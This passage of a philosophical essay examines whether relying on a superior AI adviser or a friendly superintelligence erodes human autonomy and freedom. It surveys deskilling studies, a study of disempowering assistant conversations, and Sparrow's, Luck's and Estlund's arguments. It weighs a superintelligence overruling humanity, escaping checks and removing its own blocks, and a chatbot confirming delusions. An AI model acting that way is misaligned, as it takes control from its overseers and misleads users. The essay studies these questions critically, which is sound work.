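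If you only want right answers, it is best to follow the adviser every time. Suppose you are right 70 per cent of the time and the adviser 95 per cent. Trusting yourself in a random half of your disagreements would lower your accuracy from 95 per cent to 82.5 per cent. Deferring is better however much your errors overlap with the adviser's. If you are wrong whenever the adviser is wrong, the adviser is right in every disagreement. If all its errors fall on questions that you get right, it is still right in 86 per cent of disagreements (0.30 / 0.35). Overruling it helps only on questions that you get right more often than it does, such as, perhaps, whether your back hurts.

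Someone who has seen these figures and decides always to follow the adviser is exercising her autonomy. She has reflected on how to make decisions and endorses her method, as Frankfurt and Dworkin require. Raz can agree if she could refuse the advice without unbearable consequences. He thought that following someone who knows better can be a way of acting on one's own reasons. On a relational account, it also matters whether the adviser has to explain itself to her. People already do this to some extent when they take pills a doctor prescribes.

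Keeping the decision to rely on the adviser under review is harder than making it. To notice if the adviser gets worse, she has to be able to check some of its answers. She can do that with tax or the weather by waiting to see what happens, but if it tells her not to marry someone and she follows the advice, she never finds out how the marriage would have gone.

The calculation also assumes that every question has a right answer that she and the adviser are both trying to find. There is such an answer to whether a tumour is malignant, but there may not be one to whether she should become a nurse or a nun, because that depends on what she cares about most, which she may settle partly by choosing. An adviser cannot be right about such questions 95 per cent of the time until someone sets a standard for being right. If she lets the adviser set it, she gives up deciding what counts as a right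 answer, and the calculation gave her no reason to do that.

Erler and Müller (2023), in *AI as IA*, discuss two designs for a moral adviser. One takes the values the user states and works out what they imply, processing more information than any human expert could. The user still sets the standard, but the machine takes over the reasoning. The other design questions her as Socrates might, so that she thinks more carefully for herself. This leaves her the reasoning too, though she will presumably make more mistakes. Erler and Müller also want advisers to justify every recommendation in detail, partly because a company might program one to nudge users towards the company's interests. A justification would be useful even from an honest adviser, because it gives the user specific reasons she can dispute.

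Applying a person's stated values may be harder than it sounds. Conitzer, in *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?*, argues that people would find it difficult to instruct a superintelligence sensibly, even if it were willing to follow their instructions. If he is right, a few sentences about kindness and family would leave much undecided, and the machine would have to fill the gaps itself.

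### Losing the ability to check

If always deferring reduces your skill until you are right only 60 per cent of the time, the adviser will be right in about 93 per cent of your disagreements. Your reason to defer grows stronger as your skill declines, so a policy you could once have dropped easily becomes harder to drop.

People do seem to lose or fail to develop skills in this way. *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Hamsa Bastani and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which nearly a thousand high-school students in Turkey practised mathematics with or without a chatbot. Students with an ordinary chatbot did 48 per cent better than those without one during practice, but 17 per cent worse once they lost access to it. A version that gave hints designed by teachers largely avoided the harm. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*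 (Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues, 2025) examines experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help find growths in the bowel. In examinations without AI, the doctors found at least one growth of the relevant kind in 28.4 per cent of patients before the centres introduced it and 22.4 per cent afterwards. The study was observational, so a different mix of patients or a heavier workload might explain part of the drop.

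Green, in *How AI Threatens Human Freedom*, imagines the extreme case, in which people have lost every skill that machines share with them and depend on machines for everything else. They would still choose their ends, but machines would supply all the means. Green calls them "enslaved masters". The idea comes from Alexandre Kojève's reading of Hegel, in which a master who can achieve nothing without his slave's work is himself enslaved. Green adds that choosing this dependence would not excuse it, since we ought to stop a person who tries to sell herself into slavery.

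The comparison with slavery seems too strong. A slave cannot leave, whereas people who depend on a machine may be able to relearn what they have forgotten or replace the machine with another. Green accepts dependence on fire and electricity but thinks dependence on intelligence is entirely different. His best reason is that when people delegate work to other people, someone still knows how to do it. Other people with the same knowledge can also check the work, as one surgeon can check another's. If only machines understood surgery, patients would lose this protection even though they had lost no skill of their own.

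Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, use a narrower test for when a lost skill matters. They call a person "situationally disempowered" to the extent that her beliefs are false, her value judgements are not authentically her own, or her actions do not fit her values. A sailor who has GPS and can no longer navigate by the stars has lost a skill but is not disempowered in this sense. Deference counts only if it leads to one of the three results. The test seems right about the sailor. But it concerns outcomes rather than capacities, so someone who could no longer decide anything for herself would not count as disempowered as long as a machine kept choosing what fitted her values.

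Sharma and colleagues, two of whom worked at Anthropic, applied their test to 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's assistant Claude from one week in December 2025. Because a transcript seldom reveals a person's values, they mostly measured the potential for harm. About 0.076 per cent of conversations had severe potential to distort the user's view of reality, for example because Claude confirmed a delusion. Severe cases of users handing over their moral judgements or personal decisions were rarer, though each kind occurred in more than one conversation in 10,000. They found signs that a user had adopted a distorted belief in 0.048 per cent of conversations, and that a user had acted against their own values in 0.018 per cent. They consider these figures lower bounds, because people who regret taking advice may never return to say so.

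Another Claude model did the rating. Its ratings were within one level of human raters' more than 95 per cent of the time, but that is a lenient standard on a scale with only four levels. The figures also don't measure how often people rely just as heavily on friends, priests or horoscopes. And a machine that confirms delusions is not working as intended, so the study provides little direct evidence about the effects of a superior intelligence that does work as intended.

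Its breakdown by subject shows moderate or severe potential for disempowerment in about 8 per cent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in under 1 per cent of those about software. Some users asked Claude for romantic messages, apparently sent them word for word and came back for the next one. Some people who had sent messages it drafted later regretted doing so, saying things like "it wasn't me". So people hand over decisions about love as well as tax, and an adviser's 95 per cent is hardest to interpret when the decision is about love.

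### Prediction and the shaping of wishes

A machine that could predict all your choices would not thereby take away your autonomy, because prediction does not by itself change what you want, which options you have or how anyone treats you. A husband still chooses the fish when his wife knows he will order it. If being predictable destroyed autonomy, people of firm character would have the least autonomy, since their friends know they will keep their promises.

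How the machine uses its predictions can matter more. It might act on them before you choose, for example by ordering your meal at a restaurant before you have opened the menu. You can send the meal back, and you never get anything you would not have picked. But if the machine did this with jobs, homes and friends as well, you would hardly ever decide anything. Someone who thinks autonomy consists in endorsing one's motives may see no loss, because you would endorse every result. On Raz's account there is at least a worry, because he thought of an autonomous person as partly the author of her own life, which normally requires making some of the decisions herself.

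Accurate prediction also makes it difficult to inform or advise anyone neutrally. Suppose a machine can describe a job offer to a woman in two truthful ways, and it knows that she will accept if she hears one and decline if she hears the other. Whichever it picks, it knowingly determines her decision. Saying nothing doesn't help if it can predict the effect of that too. An ordinary adviser avoids this problem only because he doesn't know how each description would affect her choice. The machine could choose its words by a rule that ignores which way she will decide, such as always giving the costs before the benefits. She could even choose the rule herself, as some patients ask their doctors to begin with the bad news. Her choice would still depend on the description, but nobody would be using the description to steer her.

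A machine that shapes people's wishes is the most serious threat of the four, and endorsement is the weakest defence against it. If the machine can give a man a desire, it can presumably also make him want to have that desire, and he will then endorse his motives as sincerely as Frankfurt's willing addict. Dworkin recognised this problem and required that people reach their endorsements independently, without influences such as hypnosis or deception that subvert their powers of reflection. Another common test is whether the person would still accept the desire after learning how he acquired it. This test detects crude manipulation, but it may miss manipulation by a machine skilful enough to make people grateful for the change in their desires.

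Shaping someone's wishes cannot always be wrong, because parents do it every day. A child who learns to like reading did not consent to this beforehand. But good parents also teach the child to question what they have taught, and schools and friends influence her in other ways. A machine might also teach people to question it and leave room for other influences, and on a relational account of autonomy, it would matter whether it did. It would be alarming if one system shaped everybody's wishes from childhood, with no rival influence and nobody able to check the result, even if each wish was harmless.

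This could happen without anyone planning it. Sharma and colleagues found that users gave a thumbs-up more often than average to conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment. They also tested a preference model, a program that scores replies so that developers can train an assistant on the scores. Its developers had trained it to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies, but it still sometimes gave the more disempowering reply a higher score. Sharma and colleagues suspect that training on short-term preferences is the cause, but they allow that people may simply have a robust desire to defer. If they do, a machine that pleased them would encourage them to defer, so protecting their autonomy would sometimes mean disappointing them.

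A kind machine might leave people's desires unchanged but quietly remove bad options, so that nobody could gamble away a house or marry someone abusive. Raz thought that autonomy is valuable only in the pursuit of what is good, and that bad options add nothing to its value. On that view, the machine takes away nothing of value as long as enough good options remain. *Revisiting Raz on Autonomy* concludes that both claims are too strong. That seems right, because a man can hardly take credit for being faithful if a machine has made him unable to cheat on his wife.

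On Raz's account, the greater danger is that people's remaining choices might become trivial. If machines settled everything important, people could end up in a comfortable version of Raz's pit, deciding only what to eat and which game to play. The machines' ability alone need not cause this, because nobody can have your friendships or raise your children for you the way a machine can do your accounts. But it would happen if people let machines make the decisions about their friendships and children too.

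### Wikler on who counts as competent

Raz requires "appropriate" mental abilities, but appropriate to what? The philosopher Daniel Wikler gave an uncomfortable answer in a chapter on whether civil liberties presuppose "roughly equal mental ability", a phrase from its subtitle as cited in *Enhancement and Civic Virtue*. He was writing about enhanced human beings, but his argument applies to any agents who arrange the world and are much more capable than we are. *Future Incompetence* (Hanson 2009) quotes him at length.

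Wikler starts with people who have mild intellectual disabilities. On certain farms they manage well and do not seem slow to themselves. In the city they do seem slow to themselves, because the majority has arranged life there to suit its own abilities, with contracts, timetables and credit. This puts them in danger, so society supervises them and takes away some of their rights to protect them. Humane governments leave them as much choice as is safe, but Wikler says nobody supposes there is a natural right to self-determination that would rule out every arrangement that disadvantages less talented people. If some people became far more intelligent and arranged society to suit themselves, ordinary adults would be to them what the farm workers are to us. Wikler asks whether the enhanced would then be within their rights to deprive the rest of their rights, presumably for humanitarian reasons,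 and answers yes.

In Wikler's argument, people are competent if they have enough ability to manage everyday life. Abler agents raise that threshold by making everyday life harder to manage. The argument therefore does not need the implausible claim that less intelligent people always have weaker rights. Anyone who accepts how society now treats people it judges incompetent has to explain why the same reasoning would not apply to everyone else.

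Classical liberalism permits competent people to restrict the liberties of incompetent people for their own good. The 2023 article *Protecting civil Liberties in a cognitively enhanced future* appeals to this tradition in arguing that enhanced people may not do the same to ordinary people. On this view, competence is a threshold that ordinary adults have already crossed, and being further above it gives nobody the right to move it. Wikler could reply that the threshold rises as life becomes more difficult, regardless of who has the right to move it.

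Under the Mental Capacity Act 2005, which applies in England and Wales, a person has the capacity to make a decision if she can understand the relevant information, retain it, weigh it and communicate her choice. If the information became complicated enough, most adults would fail this test for some decisions, as Wikler predicts. But making unwise decisions is not enough to show that someone lacks capacity, and others must take all practicable steps to help her decide before treating her as unable to. So a machine's ability to choose better than she does would not by itself show that she lacks capacity. The duty to help would matter a great deal, because a superintelligence should be very good at explaining things.

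Many philosophers also think that the ability a person needs to make a decision depends on what she stands to lose, so refusing a life-saving operation requires more understanding than choosing lunch. Powerful machines might raise the stakes, for instance if a careless signature could deprive someone of centuries of healthy life. They could also lower the stakes by making mistakes easier to reverse. Wikler's city is dangerous to its slower residents because redesigning it for them would heavily burden everyone else. A superintelligence might be able to keep the world manageable for ordinary adults with very little burden. If it instead built a world they could not cope with, and then took charge of them for that reason, it would be responsible for the incompetence it used as its justification.

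Hanson uses Wikler's argument to test paternalists. He asks whether people who feel that their superior minds justify ruling others would accept being ruled by future people with greatly enhanced minds. Someone who says no may simply dislike being ruled, or may have noticed that the people who used this argument in the past to govern women and colonised peoples were wrong about who was incompetent. A superintelligence might not make that mistake, but ordinary adults would have trouble checking whether it had.

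## Whether a benevolent superintelligence would still dominate us

If a superintelligence left people plenty of options, advised them honestly and never tampered with their wishes, they would still be running their own lives on most accounts of autonomy. Republican philosophers, who take their idea of freedom from ancient Rome, would call them unfree because the machine could stop them whenever it liked. If these philosophers are right, premise 3 of the loss argument has a good defence, since kind treatment would not make people free.

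### The kindly master

On the more familiar view, freedom as non-interference, a woman is free to publish a letter if nobody prevents her, punishes her or threatens to. Freedom as non-domination also requires that nobody could do these things at will. The usual example is a slave whose kind master lets him marry, travel and keep what he earns, and never gives him an order. Nobody interferes with him, so he seems to be free on the first view, which strikes most people as absurd. Republican philosophers explain that he is unfree because he does all this with his master's permission, which the master could withdraw at any time.

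Philip Pettit, a Princeton philosopher who has done much to revive the idea of domination, held in *Republicanism* (1997) that one agent dominates another to the extent that it can interfere, on an arbitrary basis, in certain choices that the other is in a position to make. The Romans called this relationship *dominatio*, as he notes in *Domination and Subordination* (2026). Interfering means removing one of a person's options, replacing it with a different one (for instance by attaching a penalty), misrepresenting it to her, or credibly threatening to do any of these.

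The difficult word in this definition is "arbitrary". In 1997 Pettit called power arbitrary if nothing forced its holder to respect the interests of the people affected, as those people judged them. He later preferred "uncontrolled", meaning that the person subject to the power has no control over how the holder uses it. In one of his examples, a man who drinks too much gives a friend the key to his alcohol cupboard and tells her to return it only on 24 hours' notice. When he begs for it and she refuses, she interferes with him but does not dominate him, because she is following his terms. If she kept the key on her own terms, even for his good, she would dominate him.

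Pettit demands protection only for the basic liberties, such as speaking, associating, moving house and making contracts, which everyone in a society can exercise at the same time. Under his "eyeball test", people have enough protection if they can look one another in the eye with no good reason to fear or defer to anyone because of that person's power to interfere. Laws need not provide all of this protection, because social norms or the prospect of being shunned may be enough to stop the rich from using some of their powers. Domination also comes in degrees, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists tyrants and the men of patriarchal societies as standard examples alongside slave owners.

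### Sparrow's argument

*Friendly AI will still be our master* (Sparrow, 2023) applies this theory to machines. Sparrow starts from Minsky's remark that people might be lucky enough to become the computers' pets, and argues that people should not want this. His argument has three premises.

1. People are free only if no other agent has an uncontrolled power to interfere in their choices.
2. A superintelligence, however friendly, could interfere in people's choices whenever it wanted to.
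3. People could not check this power, because the machine would be able to outwit them.

It follows that people living beside a friendly superintelligence would not be free. Sparrow calls the effort to make AI friendly a distraction and concludes that anyone who sees a real risk of superintelligence should reconsider whether to do AI research at all.

The second and third premises are predictions, which Sparrow takes from Bostrom and other writers who fear superintelligence. Anyone who doubts that superior machines would gain so much power can reject the argument by rejecting these predictions. The rest of Sparrow's article defends the first premise against possible counterexamples involving several kinds of well-behaved machine.

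Sparrow argues that a superintelligence would dominate people even if it interfered only when this was in their interests, because a benevolent dictator is still a dictator. On Pettit's definition, power is arbitrary unless something forces the powerful party to respect people's interests and people can contest its decisions.

Sparrow sees some merit in having a superintelligence ask people what they want and carry out their wishes, as an executive carries out the decisions of a legislature, but he thinks power is compatible with liberty only when it is "hostage to reason". He means that a government must justify itself to its citizens and must lose power if they remain unconvinced, in the last resort because they can overthrow it. A superintelligence could listen and explain better than any government, but people could not remove it, so it would consult them only for as long as it wanted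 to. Russell's deferential robot has the same weakness from a republican point of view, because nobody could make it wait for a human decision if its reason for waiting ever failed.

The hardest case for Sparrow is a machine built never to want to harm people. He admits that it pushes republican intuitions to their limits, and he gives two inconsistent answers. The first is that the machine could harm people if it wanted to, so they would still be subject to its whims. The second is that people would keep their freedom if the machine could not act against their interests, presumably because its design made it impossible for it ever to want to. But a machine that cannot want to harm people could still do so if, impossibly, it wanted to, so it dominates them on the first answer and leaves them free on the second. The second answer is more plausible, because a whim that a machine cannot have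 is hardly a threat. Sparrow has other reasons for not relying on such a design. He doubts that a machine with such limits on its desires would be a real agent, and that anyone could impose them on a superintelligence. He also fears that its fixed idea of people's interests might come to differ from their own.

Sparrow thinks people would fail the eyeball test too, because they would not be the machine's equals. They would try to please it as cats and dogs try to please their owners, and would find it hard to make plans while worrying about how it might respond. But inferiority does not by itself imply domination. A slow-witted citizen can look a brilliant one in the eye if the law protects them both, so to pass the test people would need only to be safe from the machine, not as intelligent as it is. Trying to please someone is also weak evidence of domination. Lovett and Pettit (2019) point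 out in *Preserving Republican Freedom* that a person may defer to someone for another reason, such as his having the deciding vote on her pay rise. Sparrow's stronger argument is that only the machine's goodwill would protect people.

Near the end of the article, he allows that there might be circumstances in which people should agree to become an AI's pets. He therefore treats freedom as a very important good that other goods could in principle outweigh.

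### Luck's reply: God, aliens and parents

Few philosophers seem to have answered Sparrow directly. Luck (2024) gives the fullest reply in *Freedom, AI and God*. Luck is prepared to accept that a friendly superintelligence would dominate people, but asks whether this would be so bad.

Luck constructs an argument about God that parallels Sparrow's argument about machines. We should want to be free, so we should not want anything to dominate us. God would dominate us, so we should not want God to exist. Luck has in mind a God who is all-powerful, all-knowing and perfectly good, and who might never intervene. Sparrow's reasons seem to apply to this God as well as to a machine. God would be benevolent, but a benevolent dictator still dominates people. God might consult people, but they could not overthrow God if they disliked the result, and they could hardly look God in the eye as equals. A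 perfectly good God also cannot want to do evil, yet few people think this stops God from being an agent, so Sparrow's doubt that machines with fixed desires are agents seems weaker. Luck concludes that anyone who hopes there is a God has to reject one of the premises, and he suggests rejecting the claim that we should want to be free, or at least free without limit.

Some people would accept the conclusion that we should not want God to exist. The philosopher Thomas Nagel, an atheist, wrote that he hoped there was no God. Others could accept that God's existence would cost people some freedom and still want God to exist for the sake of justice or eternal life. They would reject the premise that we should not want anything to dominate us, but Sparrow needs only a weaker premise, since he says only that freedom gives us a strong reason against superintelligence. Hoping that God exists also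 differs from building a machine, because God is good by definition, while a machine's goodness depends on engineers, who might get it wrong.

Luck's second argument compares two futures. In both, humanity builds a friendly superintelligence, grows rich and decadent, and decides to protect its luxury by attacking any alien civilisation that has a superintelligence or is close to having one. In the first future, the machine cannot act against human interests, and humanity destroys or dominates all sentient life. In the second, the machine can overrule people when this is right, and it stops them before they attack. Luck thinks the second future is plainly better, even though the machine dominates humanity. He infers that we should want "optimal" freedom, which is as much freedom as people can have while a suitable agent can still interfere when that is right.

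A republican can agree that the second future is better without wanting any less freedom. The basic liberties are choices that everyone can exercise at once, and attacking other civilisations is not one of them. A power that could only prevent such attacks would therefore leave people's liberty intact. But a machine able to stop all of humanity from starting a war could probably stop anything else people tried to do. Luck's comparison also leaves out a machine that can refuse to help but cannot overrule anyone. If the attack depended on the machine's help, its refusal would save the aliens, and people would keep control of everything they could do for themselves.

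Luck gives parenting as an everyday example of acceptable domination. He cites the philosopher Anca Gheaus, who argued in 2021 that parents should have some power over their children that nobody fully controls. In her view, removing that power would take so much supervision that children would lose adequate care and intimacy with their parents, which matter more than freedom from domination. She still wants the "least dominating child-rearing arrangement" that gives children what they need.

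Luck acknowledges that children are vulnerable in ways that adults are not, and he does not claim that adults are too immature to govern themselves. He uses parents' power over children only to show that domination is sometimes permissible. The example does show this, but parents' power shrinks as their children grow up, whereas a superintelligence might keep its power forever. Gheaus's standard also requires defenders of a friendly superintelligence to show that people could not get the same benefits from machines with less power over them. This would be hard to show, since weaker machines might, for example, cure most diseases, though perhaps more slowly.

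Luck does not say that building a friendly superintelligence would be good, and he is not confident that one would be the kind of agent that can dominate people. Even if all his arguments succeed, they do not refute premise 3 of the loss argument, because he accepts that people would lose some of their freedom and disputes only how much they should mind.

### A world without wrongdoing

The machine in Luck's second future overrules people once, to prevent an atrocity. The Cambridge philosophers Price and Vold ask what life would be like if machines prevented smaller wrongs every day. They argue that safe machines must be morally better than humans, because people treat one another and other animals badly, and a machine with human morals would make this worse. But such machines would presumably discourage lapses that people now take for granted, such as favouring their own tribe over strangers.

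Price and Vold admit that losing the freedom to behave badly is often progress, as with the freedom to keep slaves or to smoke in restaurants. But they doubt that people want "ethical overlords" so skilful that nobody notices the restrictions, and they compare life under such overlords to "a well-curated moral zoo".

This is a zoo partly because there are so many rules and partly because people cannot contest them. Smoking bans, in contrast, were passed by legislatures, opponents argued against them in public, and a later legislature could repeal them. People cannot contest a restriction they have not noticed, so on Pettit's theory an invisible restriction is worse than a visible one that forbids the same thing. Being able to contest the rules matters even more where people disagree about what is wrong. Some moral philosophers would condemn a father for favouring his own child if he bought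 her a piano when the money could have saved a stranger's life. If a machine quietly prevented him from buying the piano, it would have settled a question that people are still arguing about.

A superintelligence might avoid dominating us if it enforced only rules that people had chosen and could change. Price and Vold's example of a hospital system shows that somebody would still lose some freedom. A machine that allocated treatment fairly would take away some of the discretion that senior doctors have now, even if it followed rules made by an elected government. But a republican theorist need not object, because patients who depend on a doctor's discretion are to some extent under the doctor's power.

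### Whether neighbours already dominate one another

Sparrow's first premise has a more general problem. Simpson (2017), in *The Impossibility of Republican Freedom*, argues that if an unused power to interfere makes people unfree, nobody who lives in society is free. He imagines a slave with three kind masters, any two of whom could interfere with him together, though none could do so alone. Simpson thinks a republican has to say that they dominate him, because he can rely only on their goodwill. But everyone is in a similar position, since the customers in any café could join together and throw out the next person who came in. Dowding, in *Republican freedom, rights, and the coalition problem*, makes a similar objection.

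Republicans cannot simply reply that unorganised groups have no powers, because they rely on such a power themselves. A state strong enough to protect its citizens from one another could also dominate them. According to Pettit, the citizens' ability to join together and resist the state prevents this. Simpson argues that if unorganised citizens can overpower a government, they can certainly overpower one of their neighbours.

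Niko Kolodny, another critic of republicanism, suggested a test that republicans might use, though he did not endorse it. Under this test, an agent has the power to interfere only if the interference would happen when that agent decided on it and everyone else's intentions stayed the same. None of the three kind masters has this power, because each would need a partner and the other two are unwilling. Simpson replies that no single citizen could overthrow a government either, so the test would also imply that the people have no power over the state.

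If Simpson is right, Sparrow's argument applies too broadly, because it implies that people's neighbours already make them unfree. A friendly superintelligence might make this worse, but it would not take away a freedom that people had before.

Lovett and Pettit answer that a group has a power only if its members are in a position to use it. They imagine a woman who jogs through a park every evening. Any two of her neighbours could attack her together, and two of them would like to. But these two can't do it unless each knows that the other is willing and they have planned where and when to meet. In a healthy society neither is likely to find out about the other, because asking around for an accomplice is risky. So they do not dominate her, although they would if they overcame these obstacles. By contrast, white customers in a café in the segregated American South did dominate a black man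 who came in, because each knew that the others would help remove him.

Ingham and Lovett (2019), in *Republican Freedom, Popular Control, and Collective Action*, make a similar point with game theory. Suppose, with invented numbers, that keeping the woman out of the park is worth 10 to each neighbour, that joining the attack costs each of them 3, and that the attack works only if both join. If both join, each gains 10 − 3 = 7. If only one joins, he loses 3, and if neither does, both get 0. A neighbour who expects the other to stay at home therefore does better to stay at home too, even if success were worth 1,000. As long as each expects the other to stay at home, they lack the power to keep her out, however much they want to. Citizens can have power over a government because a good constitution and political culture lead them to expect that others will join them if they resist.

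This seems a good answer to Simpson, though it makes power depend on what people expect of one another, so a rumour could give a crowd a power it lacked the day before. But it does not show that a friendly superintelligence would not dominate us. A single machine that could keep the woman out of the park would gain 7 by doing so, without waiting for anyone else. Several weaker machines might not be much safer, since programs that exchange messages in milliseconds could find partners and agree on a plan far more easily than two strangers in a park. The coalition objection therefore fails to show that a superintelligence would be no worse than the neighbours.

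Kolodny's own view is a greater threat to Sparrow's argument. He thinks having a kind master is wrong mainly because it involves social inferiority, which he calls subordination. According to Pettit, Kolodny holds that subordination requires a genuine relationship and a ranking between individual, natural persons, and that ranking a person below a collective body would be a category mistake. A machine is not a natural person, so presumably it could not subordinate anyone, although its owners could. Kolodny accepts that being subject to an alien power may be objectionable in itself, but he thinks subordination is more obviously objectionable.

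This may not be a fair way to excuse the machine. Someone who has to ask permission to leave town may not care much whether a natural person gives it. In *Replies*, Kolodny also reports Elena Icardi's criticism that his theory misses a kind of objectionable inequality of power that an account of "systemic domination" can identify. A world run by machines might contain much of that inequality.

### Whether fixed motives could count as control

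Pettit distrusts goodwill because it can change. A man who thinks it wrong to interfere with his neighbour may still do it out of weakness or malice. Pettit therefore requires a check from outside the powerful person. The one exception, which Simpson mentions in a footnote, is an inner obstacle that disables the person as a phobia does. A master with a paralysing fear of confrontation, for example, might be unable to give an order even when he wanted to.

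This exception suggests a distinction between two ways of making a machine safe. Engineers might give it good aims, so that it never wanted to interfere with people, or they might block certain actions, so that it could not interfere even if it wanted to. Good aims resemble the kind master's goodwill, while a block resembles the phobia, so Pettit could count only the block as protection. But people sometimes overcome phobias with treatment, and a superintelligence might be able to remove a block from its own program. If it could, the block would protect people only if the machine's aims were also good.

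Ingham and Lovett leave more room for good aims. They say that republicans may ignore the possibility that someone has certain preferences if making it common knowledge that he lacks them would have no significant practical effect. Something is common knowledge when everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. Suppose your flatmate could lock you in, but would go to prison for many years if he did. You already live as if he would never want to, so learning this for certain would change nothing. By contrast, suppose a husband has the legal power to forbid his wife to take a job. She may be sure that he would never use it, but if employers aren't, they won't try to recruit her, and she has less reason to train for a profession. Her life would change if it were common knowledge that he would never use this power, so he dominates her.

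Suppose engineers could prove that a superintelligence would never want to interfere with anyone's basic liberties, and this proof became common knowledge. People would then make their plans as if such interference were impossible. On Ingham and Lovett's test, they could ignore the possibility of a hostile machine, so the machine would not dominate them. Sparrow does not discuss this case.

The same reasoning implies that a slave is free if the master's kindness is common knowledge. Ingham and Lovett would not welcome this conclusion, because they hold that any republican theory has to count a kind master's slave as unfree. The problem hardly arises with human masters, since nobody can be certain that a person will stay kind, but it might arise with machines. Republicans would then have to decide whether they had objected to the kind master because he might change or because he was a master.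 Lovett and Pettit seem to take the second view, since they say that virtuous self-restraint does not remove domination.

Many critics of republicanism would measure freedom by the probability of interference over time, and on that view people would be very free under a machine they could rely on completely. Simpson cites Matthew Kramer's example of a gentle giant who could overpower everyone but spends his days gathering food and meditating. Kramer thinks the giant dominates his neighbours without making them any less free. Simpson concludes that a person's freedom always depends partly on other people's virtue, so virtue must be able to protect it. Simpson's argument is probably the most promising defence of a friendly superintelligence, but relying on one machine is riskier than relying on a population, because citizens can restrain one of their number who turns wicked, whereas nobody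 could restrain the machine.

### Checks from outside

Republican theorists disagree about who must control a power to keep it from dominating someone. Lovett and Pettit report that some say the person subject to the power must control it, directly or indirectly, while others would accept control by that person's allies or by well-designed laws. If control by allies is enough, other machines could in principle keep a superintelligence in check, as the state protects a weak citizen from a strong one. Simpson remarks that the little people of Lilliput could be free beside a giant if their state had the power to protect them from him. But if people cannot control the protecting machines either, several powers would dominate them instead of one.

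Simpson also wonders whether machines with no will of their own might protect us. A device that cut off a superintelligence's electricity whenever the superintelligence exceeded a set limit would not dominate anybody, because the device would make no choices. But it would have to be simple enough for people to understand and strong enough to resist a superintelligence, and whoever could reset it would have power over everyone else.

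The example of the cupboard key suggests what successful control might look like. People could set the terms on which a superintelligence may interfere with them, and it would not dominate them by enforcing those terms, even against their wishes at the time. But the drinker can get his key back after 24 hours, and if his friend refused to return it, he could go to court or break the lock. People would need some equivalent against a superintelligence, or they would depend on its willingness to keep its word. Later generations would also need to be able to change the terms, because they would have had no part in agreeing to them.

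If only a few people decide how a superintelligence operates, they could use it to dominate everyone else. Matthieu Queloz raises a similar worry about personal AI advisers, which he thinks could help others to manipulate their users "under conditions of unequal power". In *Assessing the Risk of Domination and Depoliticized Aspiration with Personalized AI Advisors*, Lang (2025) replies that his design for an adviser, if honoured, should rule out interference by third parties. A republican would ask who could make the company honour that design.

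## Whether knowing better gives a right to decide

Having power over people is different from having the right to use it. A gunman can make a shopkeeper hand over money he has no right to. An elected president whom the army has driven into exile may still have the right to govern, even if nobody obeys him. Philosophers call the right to rule legitimate authority. An agent that has it can give people a duty to obey that doesn't depend on the threat of punishment. If a superintelligence had legitimate authority because it knew better, people would be wrong to resist it, even if it dominated them in Pettit's sense. If it had no such authority, a well-disposed machine would presumably refuse to rule uninvited, and premise 2 of the loss argument would be harder to defend.

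### From wisdom to rule

Plato thought the wise should rule. In the *Republic* he compares a city to a ship whose sailors fight over the helm, though none has learned navigation. They dismiss the one true navigator as a stargazer. He argues that cities will always be in trouble until philosophers become kings or kings become philosophers.

According to the blog Bleeding Heart Libertarians, the American philosopher David Estlund finds three claims in most arguments of this kind: some political questions have correct answers, some people know these answers better than others, and their knowledge justifies giving them authority over the rest. Estlund accepts the first two but denies that knowing better gives anyone authority.

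In *Epistemic Proceduralism and Democratic Authority*, Estlund (2009) calls the inference from knowledge to authority the expert/boss fallacy. "You might be correct", he writes, "but what makes you boss?" He admits that it would be stupid to settle a medical question by voting. But a doctor's right to operate comes mainly from the patient's consent, and most people have never consented to their government, so its authority needs some other basis.

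Estlund uses religion to test whether expertise gives a right to rule. If the people who know best should rule, then believers in the true religion, whichever it is, should rule everyone who sincerely doubts it. Few of us would accept this if the true religion turned out to be somebody else's. He therefore argues that any justification for rule must be acceptable to all "qualified" points of view. A racist's point of view is disqualified, so his objection to equality does not count, but a point of view can be qualified without being true. So even if the pope has a direct line to God, the state may not coerce atheists on the basis of Catholic doctrine. In Cato Unbound's *Expert/Boss Fallacy* (2006), Estlund applies this requirement to giving economists extra votes. Reasonable citizens could doubt that this would lead to better decisions, and he thinks that is enough to defeat the justification,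 even if the doubts are mistaken.

A superintelligence that had been right for fifty years about everything people could check would be harder to doubt. Donahue (2025) argues in *AI rule and a fundamental objection to epistocracy* that the most popular objections to rule by the wise do not apply to rule by an AI. This is plausible for complaints about the biases of human elites, but Estlund's requirement is harder to satisfy. A Catholic and an atheist could agree that a machine was superb at physics and still disagree about whether it was an expert on abortion, because each would judge its expertise partly by whether it agreed with them.

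Estlund's own theory could be used in two ways to argue that a machine has authority. One starts from his view that if it would be wrong to refuse consent to an arrangement, the arrangement can have authority as though people had consented. He has in mind juries and democracies, whose verdicts and laws can bind people even when they are mistaken, because the procedure visibly does better than chance. Someone might argue that it would likewise be wrong to refuse consent to the rule of a machine that could end famine. Estlund could reply that the machine's merits would first have to be recognisable from all qualified points of view.

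The other possible justification is a "competence gap". Adults may overrule children for their own good because children are not competent enough and adults can prevent serious mistakes. In *Epistocratic Paternalism* (2019), Estlund asks whether a large enough gap could also justify some people in ruling others who have no equal power over them. He thinks democrats need an answer, but does not claim that they lack one. He doubts that a gap is enough by itself. He also thinks there is plausibly a threshold of competence above which the gap no longer matters, much as in the liberal reply to Wikler.

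The philosopher Jason Brennan tries to avoid the fallacy of inferring a right to rule from expertise. Bet On It's *Epistocracy and the Anti-Authority Tenet* reports that he thinks uninformed and irrational voters should not be allowed to vote. He argues that incompetence can disqualify people from holding power over others, which does not imply that expertise entitles anyone to it. Compared with a superintelligence, every voter might seem incompetent. If that disqualified them all and somebody still had to govern, the machine might end up governing by default, so a democrat needs the threshold here too.

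### Raz's service conception

Joseph Raz, whose account of personal autonomy requires adequate options and independence, gave a theory of authority that is friendlier to the machine. Raz, in *The Problem of Authority*, asks how anyone could be justified in demanding that we subject our will to theirs. He answers that a legitimate authority serves the people under it by helping them do what they already have reason to do. Kirby (2017), in *The Service Conception*, sets out three conditions:

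1. Normal justification: a person would conform better to the reasons that already apply to her if she tried to follow the authority's commands than if she did not.
2. Dependence: the authority bases its commands on its own attempt to weigh those reasons.
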